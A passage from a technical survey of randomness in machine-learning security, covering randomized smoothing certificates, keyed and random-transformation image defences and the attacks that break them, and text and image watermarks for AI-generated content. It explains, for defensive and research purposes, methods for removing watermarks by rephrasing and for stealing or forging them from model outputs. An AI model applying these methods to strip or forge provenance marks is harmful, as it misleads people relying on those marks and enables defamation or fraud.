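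The 81-fold figure is less alarming than it sounds because the image had hardly any certificate to begin with. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most 0.8, whatever noise produced it, so the image's honest radius must have been below 0.01. The 28% figure is better evidence of the damage. Dahiya and colleagues note that when Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples for 17% of images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% within twice the radius. A system that relies on an inflated radius would treat many such images as safe.

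NIST's standard tests for random number generators can detect Dahiya and colleagues' attacks if enough bits are tested, although the researchers say the tests fail. The tests look for patterns in a string of bits, such as too many ones. NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for three of the relevant tests, but the subtlest attacks became noticeable only above 100,000. With a million bits, those three tests detected every attack. A good generator should pass each test in at least 980 of 1,000 runs. The crudest attack failed the test that counts ones and zeros in all 1,000 runs, and the two subtlest passed it only about 300 times. Those two could still inflate a radius 18-fold and 6-fold, but they inflated it by more than half for fewer than one image in ten.

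Testing the Gaussian values directly also helps, but it can miss attacks. At NIST's usual threshold, a standard test of whether 5,000 values come from a Gaussian distribution detected one of the two subtlest attacks but not the other. Prabhu and colleagues found that most machine-learning packages don't run statistical tests on their noise. NIST's full test suite takes hours to run, so a system can't repeat it for every image.

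Smoothing therefore needs a generator whose noise attackers can't predict before choosing an image and whose values accurately follow a bell curve. Cryptographers also want unpredictability, but cryptographic tests don't check for a bell curve, and an unpredictable generator could still produce the wrong distribution.

*Lipschitz-bounded networks* are classifiers built to limit how fast their output can change as the input changes. They use no noise, so there is no generator for an attacker to predict or corrupt. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of these networks, notes that their certificates are certain, while those of smoothing hold only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues found in 2019 that limits on the rate of change were very loose for large, expressive networks, but *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026)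 ranks both these networks and smoothing as the state of the art for input changes measured by their length.

### More noise, less accuracy

The radius R is proportional to the noise level σ, but more noise also hides more of what is in the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, using an existing denoiser and classifier. The table shows *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies to at least the given radius. The column for radius 0 shows ordinary accuracy.

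| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The sudden zeros appear because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies, so the largest possible radius is 3.2σ, which is 0.8 in the first row and 1.6 in the second.

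No single σ is best for both small and large radii, so Sun and colleagues choose σ separately for each image. An attacker could then alter the image to change which σ is chosen. To guard against this, they choose σ with a second smoothed classifier and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, one for the choice of σ and one for the classification. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

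Certified accuracy has improved considerably since 2019. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest figures for ImageNet in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They noticed that diffusion models misestimate the noise and produce distorted images, so they trained the classifier on the distortions it handled worst.

| Radius on ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
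|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 60.6% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 48.0% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 33.6% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 17.0% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | not reported | 29% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, so their percentages could easily be off by five points or more. They also used one classifier with σ = 0.5 for radii up to 1.5 and another with σ = 1 for larger radii, whereas Sun and colleagues used a single system for every radius. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of images at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 43% and 22% for Cohen and colleagues.

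Work in 2026 has also tried to reduce the computation that certification requires. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrates its predictions on known examples. Such calibration normally assumes that new images resemble the examples, but an attacker's images may not. Lin and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. They argue that the certificates remain valid and report higher accuracy than ordinary smoothing. Their figures aren't directly comparable with those from ordinary smoothing, though, because their method estimates the vote from the approximation instead of classifying noisy copies.

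### Which changes a certificate covers

A certified radius of 1 is a modest guarantee for a photograph. Raising all 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture by one brightness level, which nobody would notice, is a change of length √150,528/255, or 1.52. This is larger than the hummingbird's certified radius of 1.163, so its certificate doesn't cover the change.

This matters because many researchers limit the largest change to any one pixel value, called the *ℓ∞ norm*, instead of the overall length. A certificate of radius R in an image with d values covers changes of up to R/√d in every value at once. For radius 1, that is 4.6 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, but only 0.66 on ImageNet. Even radius 3, which Hedayatnia and colleagues could certify for 29% of their photographs, covers slightly less than two levels. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via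 Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports that Gaussian certificates converted this way still give state-of-the-art results for the ℓ∞ norm.

Higher resolution increases the guaranteed radius but not the guarantee for each pixel. Cohen and colleagues proved that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the radius, because the classifier can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise, so the system can add twice as much. But the image then has four times as many values, so √d also doubles, and the radius divided by √d stays the same.

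Many ordinary changes are also too large for any of these certificates to cover. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by a few pixels alters so many values that the total length of the change is usually well above 3, although a person would still see the same bird. An attacker who can put a large sticker on an object or submit a different picture is not limited to small changes either. A certificate guarantees only that g's answer is stable, so if g mistakes a bee for a hummingbird, the certificate can guarantee the same mistake on every similar image.

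Publishing the radius can save an attacker work. Dahiya and colleagues describe an attack by Cullen and others that uses the certificate to search only outside the region where no adversarial example exists. This attack succeeded more often than the best previous attacks.

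## Image classifiers with secret keys or random transformations

Other defences for image classifiers use randomness without offering a certificate. Some scramble every image with a secret key, and others transform each image at random before classifying it. Researchers judge them by *robust accuracy*, the share of test images a classifier still gets right under attack. Stronger attacks than those tried could lower the reported figures.

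### Scrambling images with a key

Most attacks use the *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how much each pixel affects the result. In a keyed defence, the defender trains the network on images scrambled with a secret key, then scrambles each new image the same way. This is meant to stop attackers from calculating the gradient, because they can't reproduce the scrambling without the key.

Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, argue that a key gives the defender an "information advantage", because an attacker preparing an image can allow for ordinary random noise but not for a key they don't know. In their simplest design, the key determines how all the pixels are rearranged. Up to 25 networks, each with its own key, classify the image, and the system adds up their scores. On CIFAR-10, the attacks they tried raised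 the error rate from 39.0% to at most 39.8%. But even without an attack, the system made more errors than a classifier without scrambling, which had an error rate of 21%, because rearranging all the pixels destroys the local patterns that image classifiers rely on.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, kept more of an image's patterns by scrambling only within small blocks. A block of 4 by 4 pixels has 48 colour values, and one version rearranges them in the same secret order in every block. There are 48! possible orders, so the key is about 203 bits. Another version encrypts half the values. The encrypting version classified 92.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 91.5% under an attack that could change each value by up to 8 brightness levels. An adversarially trained network scored 83.8% and 46.4%.

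AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker may have the network's parameters, but not the key or any output computed with it. The condition on outputs is hard to meet. For example, they suggest storing the key in self-driving cars, but anyone can hold up an altered road sign and watch how such a car reacts.

### Attacks that do without the key

A change that fools one network often fools another trained on similar images, so an attacker can develop the change on a substitute network. AprilPyone and Kiya tested their defence against attacks developed on substitutes trained with other keys, and it resisted them well.

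*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian et al., 2022) describes a better method for an attacker who has the network's parameters and the public training images. The attacker replaces the secret scrambling step with a new function and trains that function until the rest of the network labels ordinary images correctly. The result is a complete classifier that doesn't need the key. The attacker can calculate its gradients, use them to create an adversarial example, and submit that example to the real system.

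This attack reduced the pixel-shuffling defence's accuracy from 97% to 0%. The attacker did not guess any of the 203 bits, but learned enough about the scrambling from the parameters to replace it. As with the cipher that swaps letters, the number of possible keys was a poor measure of how much the system leaked.

Rusu and colleagues also designed their own keyed defence, with a 64-bit key. The classifier was right 93% of the time with the correct key. When they tried 100,000 random keys, it was right about 30% of the time on average with a wrong key, and 57% with the best one. The average wrong key therefore did three times as well as blind guessing among ten classes, whereas a wrong key in a good cipher produces gibberish. The replacement attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 35%, and Rusu and colleagues don't claim that it is robust.

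AprilPyone and Kiya, with a co-author, later conceded in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) that carefully designed attacks can bypass their earlier defence. Their new version picks one of five keys at random for each image. It also hides the parameters of the network's first and last layers, which Rusu and colleagues' attacker would need. An attacker who prepared one key of their own fooled it on 8.5% of ImageNet photographs, and one who prepared five keys fooled it on 14.8%. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was about 72%, compared with 80% for the undefended network. MaungMaung and colleagues say the new version needs further testing.

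### Hidden groups of classes

A key can also hide what a network has learned to distinguish. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, train M small classifiers, each of which separates the classes into two secret, random groups. One might learn to tell cats, frogs and ships from everything else. Each class's codeword lists its group in each classifier. The system compares the M answers for a new image with the codewords and outputs the class with the closest one, or abstains if more than a fraction r of the answers differ from that codeword.

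Suppose an attacker wants to turn a cat into a dog. About half the classifiers put cats and dogs in the same group, so their answers already match the dog's codeword. The attacker has to flip the answers of the other half. If each of those resists with probability at least δ, then at least δ/2 of all the answers will still be wrong for a dog on average. The chance that the system outputs "dog" is therefore at most

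exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²), provided δ/2 is greater than r.

With 500 classifiers, δ = 30% and r = 5%, this is e^−10, or about one in 22,000.

The attacker may know how the defender draws the groups, but must choose the change to the image before the draw. In that respect this is a public-distribution guarantee, although it depends on an unproved assumption about δ. Shi and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 with changes developed on an ordinary ten-class network. It held for most pairs of classes, but it failed for many images when the attacker's target class was frog. Frogs may look so distinctive that a network learns to detect them whatever group they are in.

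A stronger test would use attacks designed for random groups. With ten classes, only 256 groupings separate cats from dogs, so an attacker could train a classifier for each and look for a change to the image that fools as many of them as possible.

The proof also allows only one batch of queries, all written before the attacker sees any answers. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that adapt over tens of thousands of queries. Such an attack might start from an image the system gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original, checking the label at each step. The attacker learns from these labels where the system's decisions change, which is enough for the attack even if the groups stay secret.

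### Attacking the average

Defenses that use random transformations rely on the attacker not knowing how the system will resize, crop or otherwise alter a particular image. A change that fools the classifier at one size may fail at another, but an attacker can look for one that works across most sizes.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed the standard method, called *expectation over transformation*. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that maximizes

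E[log P(wrong class | t(x′))],

where t is a random transformation and E is the average over its distribution. At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, calculates the gradient for each, and follows their average. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the wrong class's score by 3 under one transformation and 2 under another, but lowers it by 1 under each of two more. The average effect is +0.75, so the attacker brightens the pixel. They then draw new transformations and repeat the process.

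The attacker needs to know only the distribution of transformations, not which one the defender will draw. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 photographs, which fooled a classifier under 96.4% of random transformations on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered pattern. In 100 photographs of it from different angles, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

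In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference. One defence enlarged a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size and placed it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame. This allows 12,528 combinations, or fewer than 14 bits of randomness. Its designers had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had called a much larger attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead drew new combinations at each step of their attack. This reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

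The method also reduced the accuracy of a random cropping and rescaling defence to 0%. The defence's designers had called it "particularly crucial" that the attacker had no access to the randomly drawn values. Another defence switched off random parts of the network, and averaging ten random draws at each step was enough to defeat it.

The same attack can't break a smoothing certificate. It searches for a small change to the image that makes the wrong class win on average, and the smoothing theorem guarantees that no such change exists within the certified radius. Random resizing and cropping have no such guarantee, and Athalye and colleagues found changes that made classifiers using them choose the wrong class.

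Randomness may still make an attack harder. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) defeated three randomized defences, but more randomness forced them to use more steps or larger changes. They suggest that this could protect systems where an attacker has to act in real time. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument, saying that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. That seems right if the attacker can prepare an image in advance. But having to make larger changes does hinder an attacker if a person might notice them.

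### Submitting the same image again

Fresh randomness can also help an attacker who resubmits an image until the classifier errs, as Lucas and colleagues describe. If the classifier is right about an image x with probability p(x) on each independent try, it is right on all N tries with probability p(x)^N.

With a fixed seed, all N answers are the same, so before the defender draws the seed, the probability that they will all be right is still p(x). Averaging over images gives

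E[p(x)^N] ≤ E[p(x)] = expected accuracy with a fixed seed.

The inequality is strict if N is at least 2 and some images have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Four images show how large the gap can be:

| Image | Right on one try | Right on ten fresh tries | Right on ten tries with a fixed seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% |
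| Average | 60% | 34% | 60% |

The result holds on average over seeds, so an unlucky seed could still make the classifier wrong about image B every time. The result also holds only if the attacker chooses the image without knowing anything about the seed.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes. Accuracy fell as the attacker made more tries against fresh noise, even when each vote used 100 copies, but stayed the same with fixed noise.

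Lucas and colleagues then tested attackers who use gradients to alter the image. Fixed and fresh noise gave the same robust accuracy once each vote included about five noisy copies of the image. They concluded that smoothing's practical robustness comes from combining answers at several nearby points, not from unpredictability. Smoothing loses its certificate if the attacker knows the noise, yet this knowledge made little difference to their attacks. They suggested studying this further.

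They found almost no difference for a second defence, which adds noise to an image and then shifts it slightly towards images its model scores as typical. The third, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model before classifying the image. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns, and 88% with fresh noise. Three alternating patterns did as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues inferred that most of the protection comes from removing the noise.

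Fixed defences are also easier to test, because a researcher can check many nearby images without the answers changing between tries. Lucas and colleagues searched grids of points along one to six directions around each image. For one defence known to hide its gradients, the grid search found 95% of the images they knew to be vulnerable, while a single run of a standard gradient attack found 63%. A gap like this is a sign that the gradient attack is missing adversarial examples. On an undefended network, the gradient attack found 92%.

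Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, and testing a fixed version of any defence that does use it.

### Newer tests of diffusion defences

Later work casts doubt on the DiffPure result. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the exact noise the system would use, as if its seed had leaked. The diffusion defences they tested lost most of their robustness under this attack. The researchers concluded that these defences work mainly because the attacker can't tell which change would be most effective, and that they may be poor at removing adversarial changes.

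The two experiments may have fixed different sources of noise. A diffusion model can add noise at the start and again at each cleaning step. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a version that did both kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the starting noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew both. A version with noise only at the start lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. Lucas and colleagues describe fixing only DiffPure's starting noise. If the cleaning steps still used fresh noise, their 67% would not show how well a fully predictable version works.

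Their attack may also have been too weak. DiffPure's designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.83% and says researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such tests. *ADBM* (2024) argues that a reliable test of DiffPure needs exact gradients, many steps and many random draws at each step, which takes a lot of computation.

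Averaging over random draws doesn't always defeat a random defence. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 69% against an attack that used one draw per step and 56% against one that averaged ten. It may be that some small change to the image fools the classifier under each noise pattern, but no single change fools it under most patterns. If so, fresh noise would help even against an attacker who knows the whole distribution. But there is no proof that DiffPure's noise works this way, so a better attack could reduce the 56% further.

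### Attackers who can only ask questions

An attacker without the network's parameters has to learn from its answers, for example by submitting two slightly different images and seeing which comes closer to fooling it. If the answers vary randomly, any difference between the two answers may be due to chance. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness makes such attacks less effective.

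Suppose the system outputs only a label, and a small change to the image raises the chance of a mistake from 50% to 51%. The attacker would have to submit each version about 5,000 times before the typical random error in the comparison shrank to the size of the difference. Fixing the seed removes this obstacle. Randomness therefore makes it harder to search for a good image, although it helps an attacker who already has one that works occasionally.

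A defender might try to get both benefits by using a keyed pseudorandom function to compute the noise from the image. Each image would then always get the same noise, unrelated to the noise for any other image. But the attacker could change one pixel by one brightness level and get new noise, with almost the same chance of success as before. Sharad and colleagues rule out such near-copies in their definition of a successful attack by allowing only one attempt per original image. A real system would have to recognize the copies or limit the number of attempts.

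## Watermarks that only a key holder can detect

A keyed pseudorandom function can also hide a mark in text written by a language model. The model uses random numbers to choose its words. If the provider computes those numbers from a secret key, it can later check whether a text's words fit the key, while the text looks ordinary to anyone without the key.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" and few readers would care which. The watermark replaces the usual random number with one computed from the key and the last few tokens.

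### The Gumbel method

Scott Aaronson proposed an early version in 2022. For each candidate token, the keyed function takes the candidate and the last few tokens and returns a number r between 0 and 1. If p is the probability the model gives the candidate, the watermark chooses the candidate with the largest r^(1/p). For example:

| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
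| grey | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Here the model writes "grey". The values of r would be different after other words, and on average each candidate wins exactly as often as the model's probability for it. For a candidate with probability p, r^(1/p) is below a given number t with probability t^p, so its density at t is p × t^(p−1). The other candidates' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so their values are all below t with probability t^(1−p). Multiplying this by the density gives p for every t between 0 and 1, so the candidate wins with probability p.

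To test a text, the key holder recomputes r for each token that appears in it and calculates

S = Σ −log(1 − r).

This requires neither the prompt nor the model. If the writer didn't use the key, each r is a random number, so each term has a mean and standard deviation of 1. For n tokens, S follows a Gamma(n, 1) distribution, with mean n and standard deviation √n. Unmarked texts of 400 tokens score 400 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and about one in a thousand scores above 465.

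Marked text scores higher because the method favours tokens with a high r. The term averages 1.5 when the model chooses between two equally likely tokens and 2.08 when it chooses among four. A 400-token text in which every token was chosen from two equally likely options would therefore score about 600, ten standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

If only one token is possible, the term averages 1, as in unmarked text. Anthropic's example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", which only "Mathematica" can complete. If nine tokens in ten were like this and the rest were choices between two equally likely options, 400 tokens would score about 420, compared with about 400 for unmarked text. Watermarks in short texts are also hard to detect. Even if every token in a 40-token text were a choice between two equally likely options, the text would score about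 60, just below the 62 or so needed to keep false alarms to one in a thousand.

The false-alarm rate is a secret-value guarantee because it depends on the writer choosing the words without knowing r. Someone with the key could deliberately choose words that score highly.

### Watermarks in use

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token by a tournament. In a tournament with one round, the model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities, and the keyed function gives every token a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a random choice settles ties. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, and "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" 0. "Grey" wins only if both candidates are "grey", so the probability of "overcast" rises to 75%. With the scores reversed it falls to 25%, so the average over all keys is still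 50%. Real tournaments have more rounds, with new scores in each. The detector checks whether a text's tokens have more ones than chance would produce.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of this method. The EU AI Act has required providers since 2 August to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that providers had until 2 December to make older models comply. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that use the watermark worldwide. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. Anthropic offers its detector only to selected organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers.

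OpenAI followed in October with a watermark called textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to apply it by default only in the EU, and that business customers elsewhere can switch it on. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

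textGrain leaves the model some freedom that the Gumbel method removes. In the Gumbel method, the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token completely, so the model may answer the same question in the same words every time. textGrain only shifts the probabilities, and its designers set a limit on how much randomness the key may take away. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, gives a simplified example from the technical report's first author, Xiang Li. If "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, half the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%.

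At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector found textGrain's mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI says detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, as one would expect, since it allows less choice of words. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, describes another way to keep answers varied, which uses the Gumbel method with several secret keys. It reports detection rates of 91–95% at a 0.1% false alarm rate.

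### Removing a mark without the key

Keeping the key secret does not prevent *removal* of the watermark. The mark consists only of word choices, so it disappears if somebody replaces those words with their own. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove its mark completely, but replacing every word will.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Maryland, measured how well watermark removal works without access to a key or detector. The researchers tested four watermarks on texts of about 360 tokens, allowing a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. After another language model rephrased the texts, 70% to 95% escaped detection, depending on the watermark.

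Replacing randomly chosen words was less effective. With a two-key version of the Gumbel method, 7% of texts escaped detection after 10% of the words were replaced, 27% after 20%, and 77% after 40%. textGrain seems more fragile. 樊 reports that replacing 10% of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms cut its detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. The tests used different models, texts and error rates, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

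Theory also gives a reason to expect textGrain to be more fragile. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyse the basic version of textGrain on ever longer texts. As the number of tokens n grows, the share of tokens still carrying the mark shrinks like n^−a, and the probability that the model chooses anything but the most likely token shrinks like n^−b. The best possible detector can still find a Gumbel mark if 2a + b is less than 1, but a textGrain mark only if 2a + 2b is less than 1. If a and b are both 0.3, the sums are 0.9 and 1.2, so only the Gumbel mark is detectable. Preserving some randomness doesn't have to make a mark this much harder to detect, because the paper describes another scheme that leaves the model just as much randomness and is still detectable in a case where textGrain is not.

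### Forging a mark

*Forgery* means watermarking content that the provider's model did not make, and it normally requires the key. Someone with the key can compute r for every possible token and write a defamatory article that appears to come from Claude.

The key must also stay secret for as long as the marks are needed as evidence, because if it leaked, nobody could distinguish the marks on older texts from forgeries. A provider could limit the damage by changing keys regularly, but its detector would then have to try every old key on each text. With ten keys and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for each, almost 1% of unmarked texts would set off at least one alarm.

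Someone without the key can make a forgery by changing a few words in a text the provider watermarked, for example by adding a "not" to medical advice. Most of the watermark survives, so the detector still attributes the text to the provider.

An attacker can also learn part of the watermark's rule from the model's outputs. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) compared how often each token followed particular preceding tokens in marked text and in ordinary text. A token that was unusually common in the marked text was probably one that the key favoured in that context. The attacker never finds the key, but can use these preferences to write new text that passes as marked. The researchers reported that queries costing less than $50 were enough to forge or remove several leading watermarks with an average success rate of over 80%.

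Forging a watermark is much harder when the keyed function uses more preceding tokens, because an attacker has to observe the same preceding tokens many times to learn which token the key favours after them. Even 1,000 common tokens form a million possible pairs and a billion possible triples. Milis and colleagues tried the attack on the Gumbel method with two keys. It forged a mark on most of their test texts when the function used two preceding tokens, but on at most 3% with three.

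Using more preceding tokens also makes the mark easier to remove. If the function uses h preceding tokens, changing one token affects its own r and those of the next h tokens. If someone changes a random share e of the tokens, a share (1 − e)^(h+1) of the original values survives:

| Preceding tokens used | Possible combinations of 1,000 tokens | Survive a 10% change | Survive a 25% change |
|---|---|---|---|
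| 1 | 1,000 | 81% | 56% |
| 2 | 1 million | 73% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 billion | 66% | 32% |

Three tokens seem a sensible choice because they greatly improve protection against forgery, with a moderate loss of resistance to light editing. Rephrasing removes most marks anyway. Falsely accusing a provider's model of writing something may also do more harm than missing a mark. A study for the European Commission (2026) assesses watermarks partly by how well they resist editing and how hard they are to learn and forge.

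### What the key holder can learn

A secret key stops outsiders from checking who used a model, but the key holder can test anyone's writing. Anthropic says its Claude watermark identifies neither the user nor the conversation. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) notes that the watermark has still led to accusations of surveillance, and that people who dislike being tracked rephrase their text to avoid it.

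One proposed watermark reveals little about any single text, even to someone with the key. A keyed function labels every complete answer "green" or "red". In one version, the model returns every green answer it writes, but discards a red one 63% of the time and tries again. If half of all possible answers are green, about 73% of the answers it returns will be green, compared with half of the texts that people write. The model is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely as a person to produce a green essay, so a green label is very weak evidence that a student used the model.

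The labels can still be used to estimate how much of a large collection the model wrote. If 600 of 1,000 essays are green, the model probably wrote about (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.73 − 0.5), or 43%, of them. Han and Hashimoto's limit on the evidence in each text holds for every key, so a leaked key would not expose individual writers either. A university could use this scheme to measure how common AI writing is, but not to identify who used AI.

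### Patterns in images

Many image watermarks add a faint pattern to the pixels. If a provider adds the same pattern to every image, an attacker can estimate it by averaging many images, because the differences between the pictures average out and the pattern remains. Suppose the pattern changes a pixel by 2 brightness levels, while the pictures themselves vary by 60 levels at that pixel. Averaging 10,000 images reduces the variation to 60/√10,000, or 0.6 levels, which is small enough to reveal the pattern. The attacker can then subtract the pattern from a marked image or add it to a photograph. The attacker needs only the pattern, not the key that produced it, as with the fixed random vector that Carlini and colleagues warned about.

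A keyed function could produce a different pattern for each image, as it does for each run of words, but the detector must compute the same pattern again later. This is harder for images because saving or cropping a photograph changes its pixel values, while copying a run of three words leaves the words unchanged.

Kassis and Hengartner (2025) argue in *UnMarker* that an image watermark can survive ordinary editing only if it alters how strongly coarse and fine detail appear across the image. Their attack changes those strengths without the key, the detector or any knowledge of the scheme. After the attack, the most resistant watermark they tested was detectable in only 43% of images. They conclude that watermarks are not a viable defence against deepfakes.

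An attacker may need only one marked image to forge a watermark. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues presented such an attack in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (NeurIPS 2025). They trained a network to judge whether an image contains artificial distortions, using distortions they generated themselves instead of real watermarks. The network then helped them separate an unfamiliar watermark from a single image and transfer it to another. The attack worked on several watermarks of the kind that a provider adds after generating the image.

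In April 2026, a developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID, Google's image watermark. Google denied the claim. A successful attack would now affect more than Google's images, because OpenAI also uses SynthID. OpenAI began adding the watermark to its images in May (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026) and to its audio in July.

### Watermarks that outsiders cannot notice

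An outsider can sometimes detect the Gumbel method's watermark. The method preserves the model's probabilities on average over all keys, but a provider normally uses one key for a long time. An unmarked model that completes the same sentence 100 times might write "overcast" 50 times and "grey" 50 times, while the Gumbel method with a single key would pick the same word every time. Watermark stealing exploits the same regularity.

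Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) set out to prevent this in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. They call a watermark *undetectable* if no efficient observer without the key can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one noticeably better than by guessing. The observer may choose the prompts and make as many queries as they have time for. An undetectable watermark can't noticeably reduce the quality of the text, because an observer could detect the mark by measuring such a loss.

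The model begins each answer with ordinary random choices, without a watermark, until this opening has enough entropy. Reaching 128 bits, for example, would take 128 tokens if each were a choice between two equally likely options. For each later choice, the keyed function takes the whole opening and a position number as input, instead of the last few tokens. Two answers almost never have the same opening, even if the question is the same, so the function practically never receives the same input twice. Its outputs therefore look like fresh random numbers to anyone who can't break the function. The key holder tests a text by trying each point where the opening could have ended.

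This guarantee relies on a secret value and, like the security of encryption, on an unproved assumption. Outsiders can see the opening, but without the key they can't use it to compute the drawn values that could reveal the mark.

However, changing one word of the opening changes all the later random numbers. Christ, Gunn and Zamir reduce this problem by starting a new opening at intervals, so that the key holder can detect the mark in any sufficiently long unedited passage. Small edits throughout the text can still destroy the mark.

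*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) addresses this with a *pseudorandom code*. An error-correcting code adds structure to a string of bits so that a receiver can recognise the string even if some bits change. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the key can find that structure. A simplified key might be a list of triples of positions, such as 4, 17 and 52, where the three bits must include an even number of ones. A truly random string passes half of these checks on average. A string from the code passes about 76% if 10% of its bits are flipped at random, and about 56% if 25% are flipped. With 1,000 checks that overlap little, the string with 25% of its bits flipped passes about 562, while a random string passes about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16.

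To mark a text, the provider draws a new string from the code for each answer and uses it in place of random bits. For example, suppose the model writes in bits and the next bit should be 1 with probability 30%. If the code's bit is 0, the model writes 0. If it is 1, the model writes 1 with probability 60%. Since half the code's bits are ones, the overall probability of writing 1 is still 30%. The text doesn't match the code's string exactly, but these mismatches and any later edits count as errors in the code.

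Triples would be too easy to find in practice, because a 1,000-bit string has only about 166 million, and a computer can test each one on many outputs. Real schemes use longer checks and hide them by adding random errors to the string. Christ and Gunn prove that their strings look random if certain problems about finding hidden patterns in noisy equations are hard. They also prove that the mark survives even if a constant fraction of the bits are randomly changed or deleted. This second proof doesn't cover rephrasing, because those changes aren't random, and a person can rephrase a text without knowing whether it has a mark.

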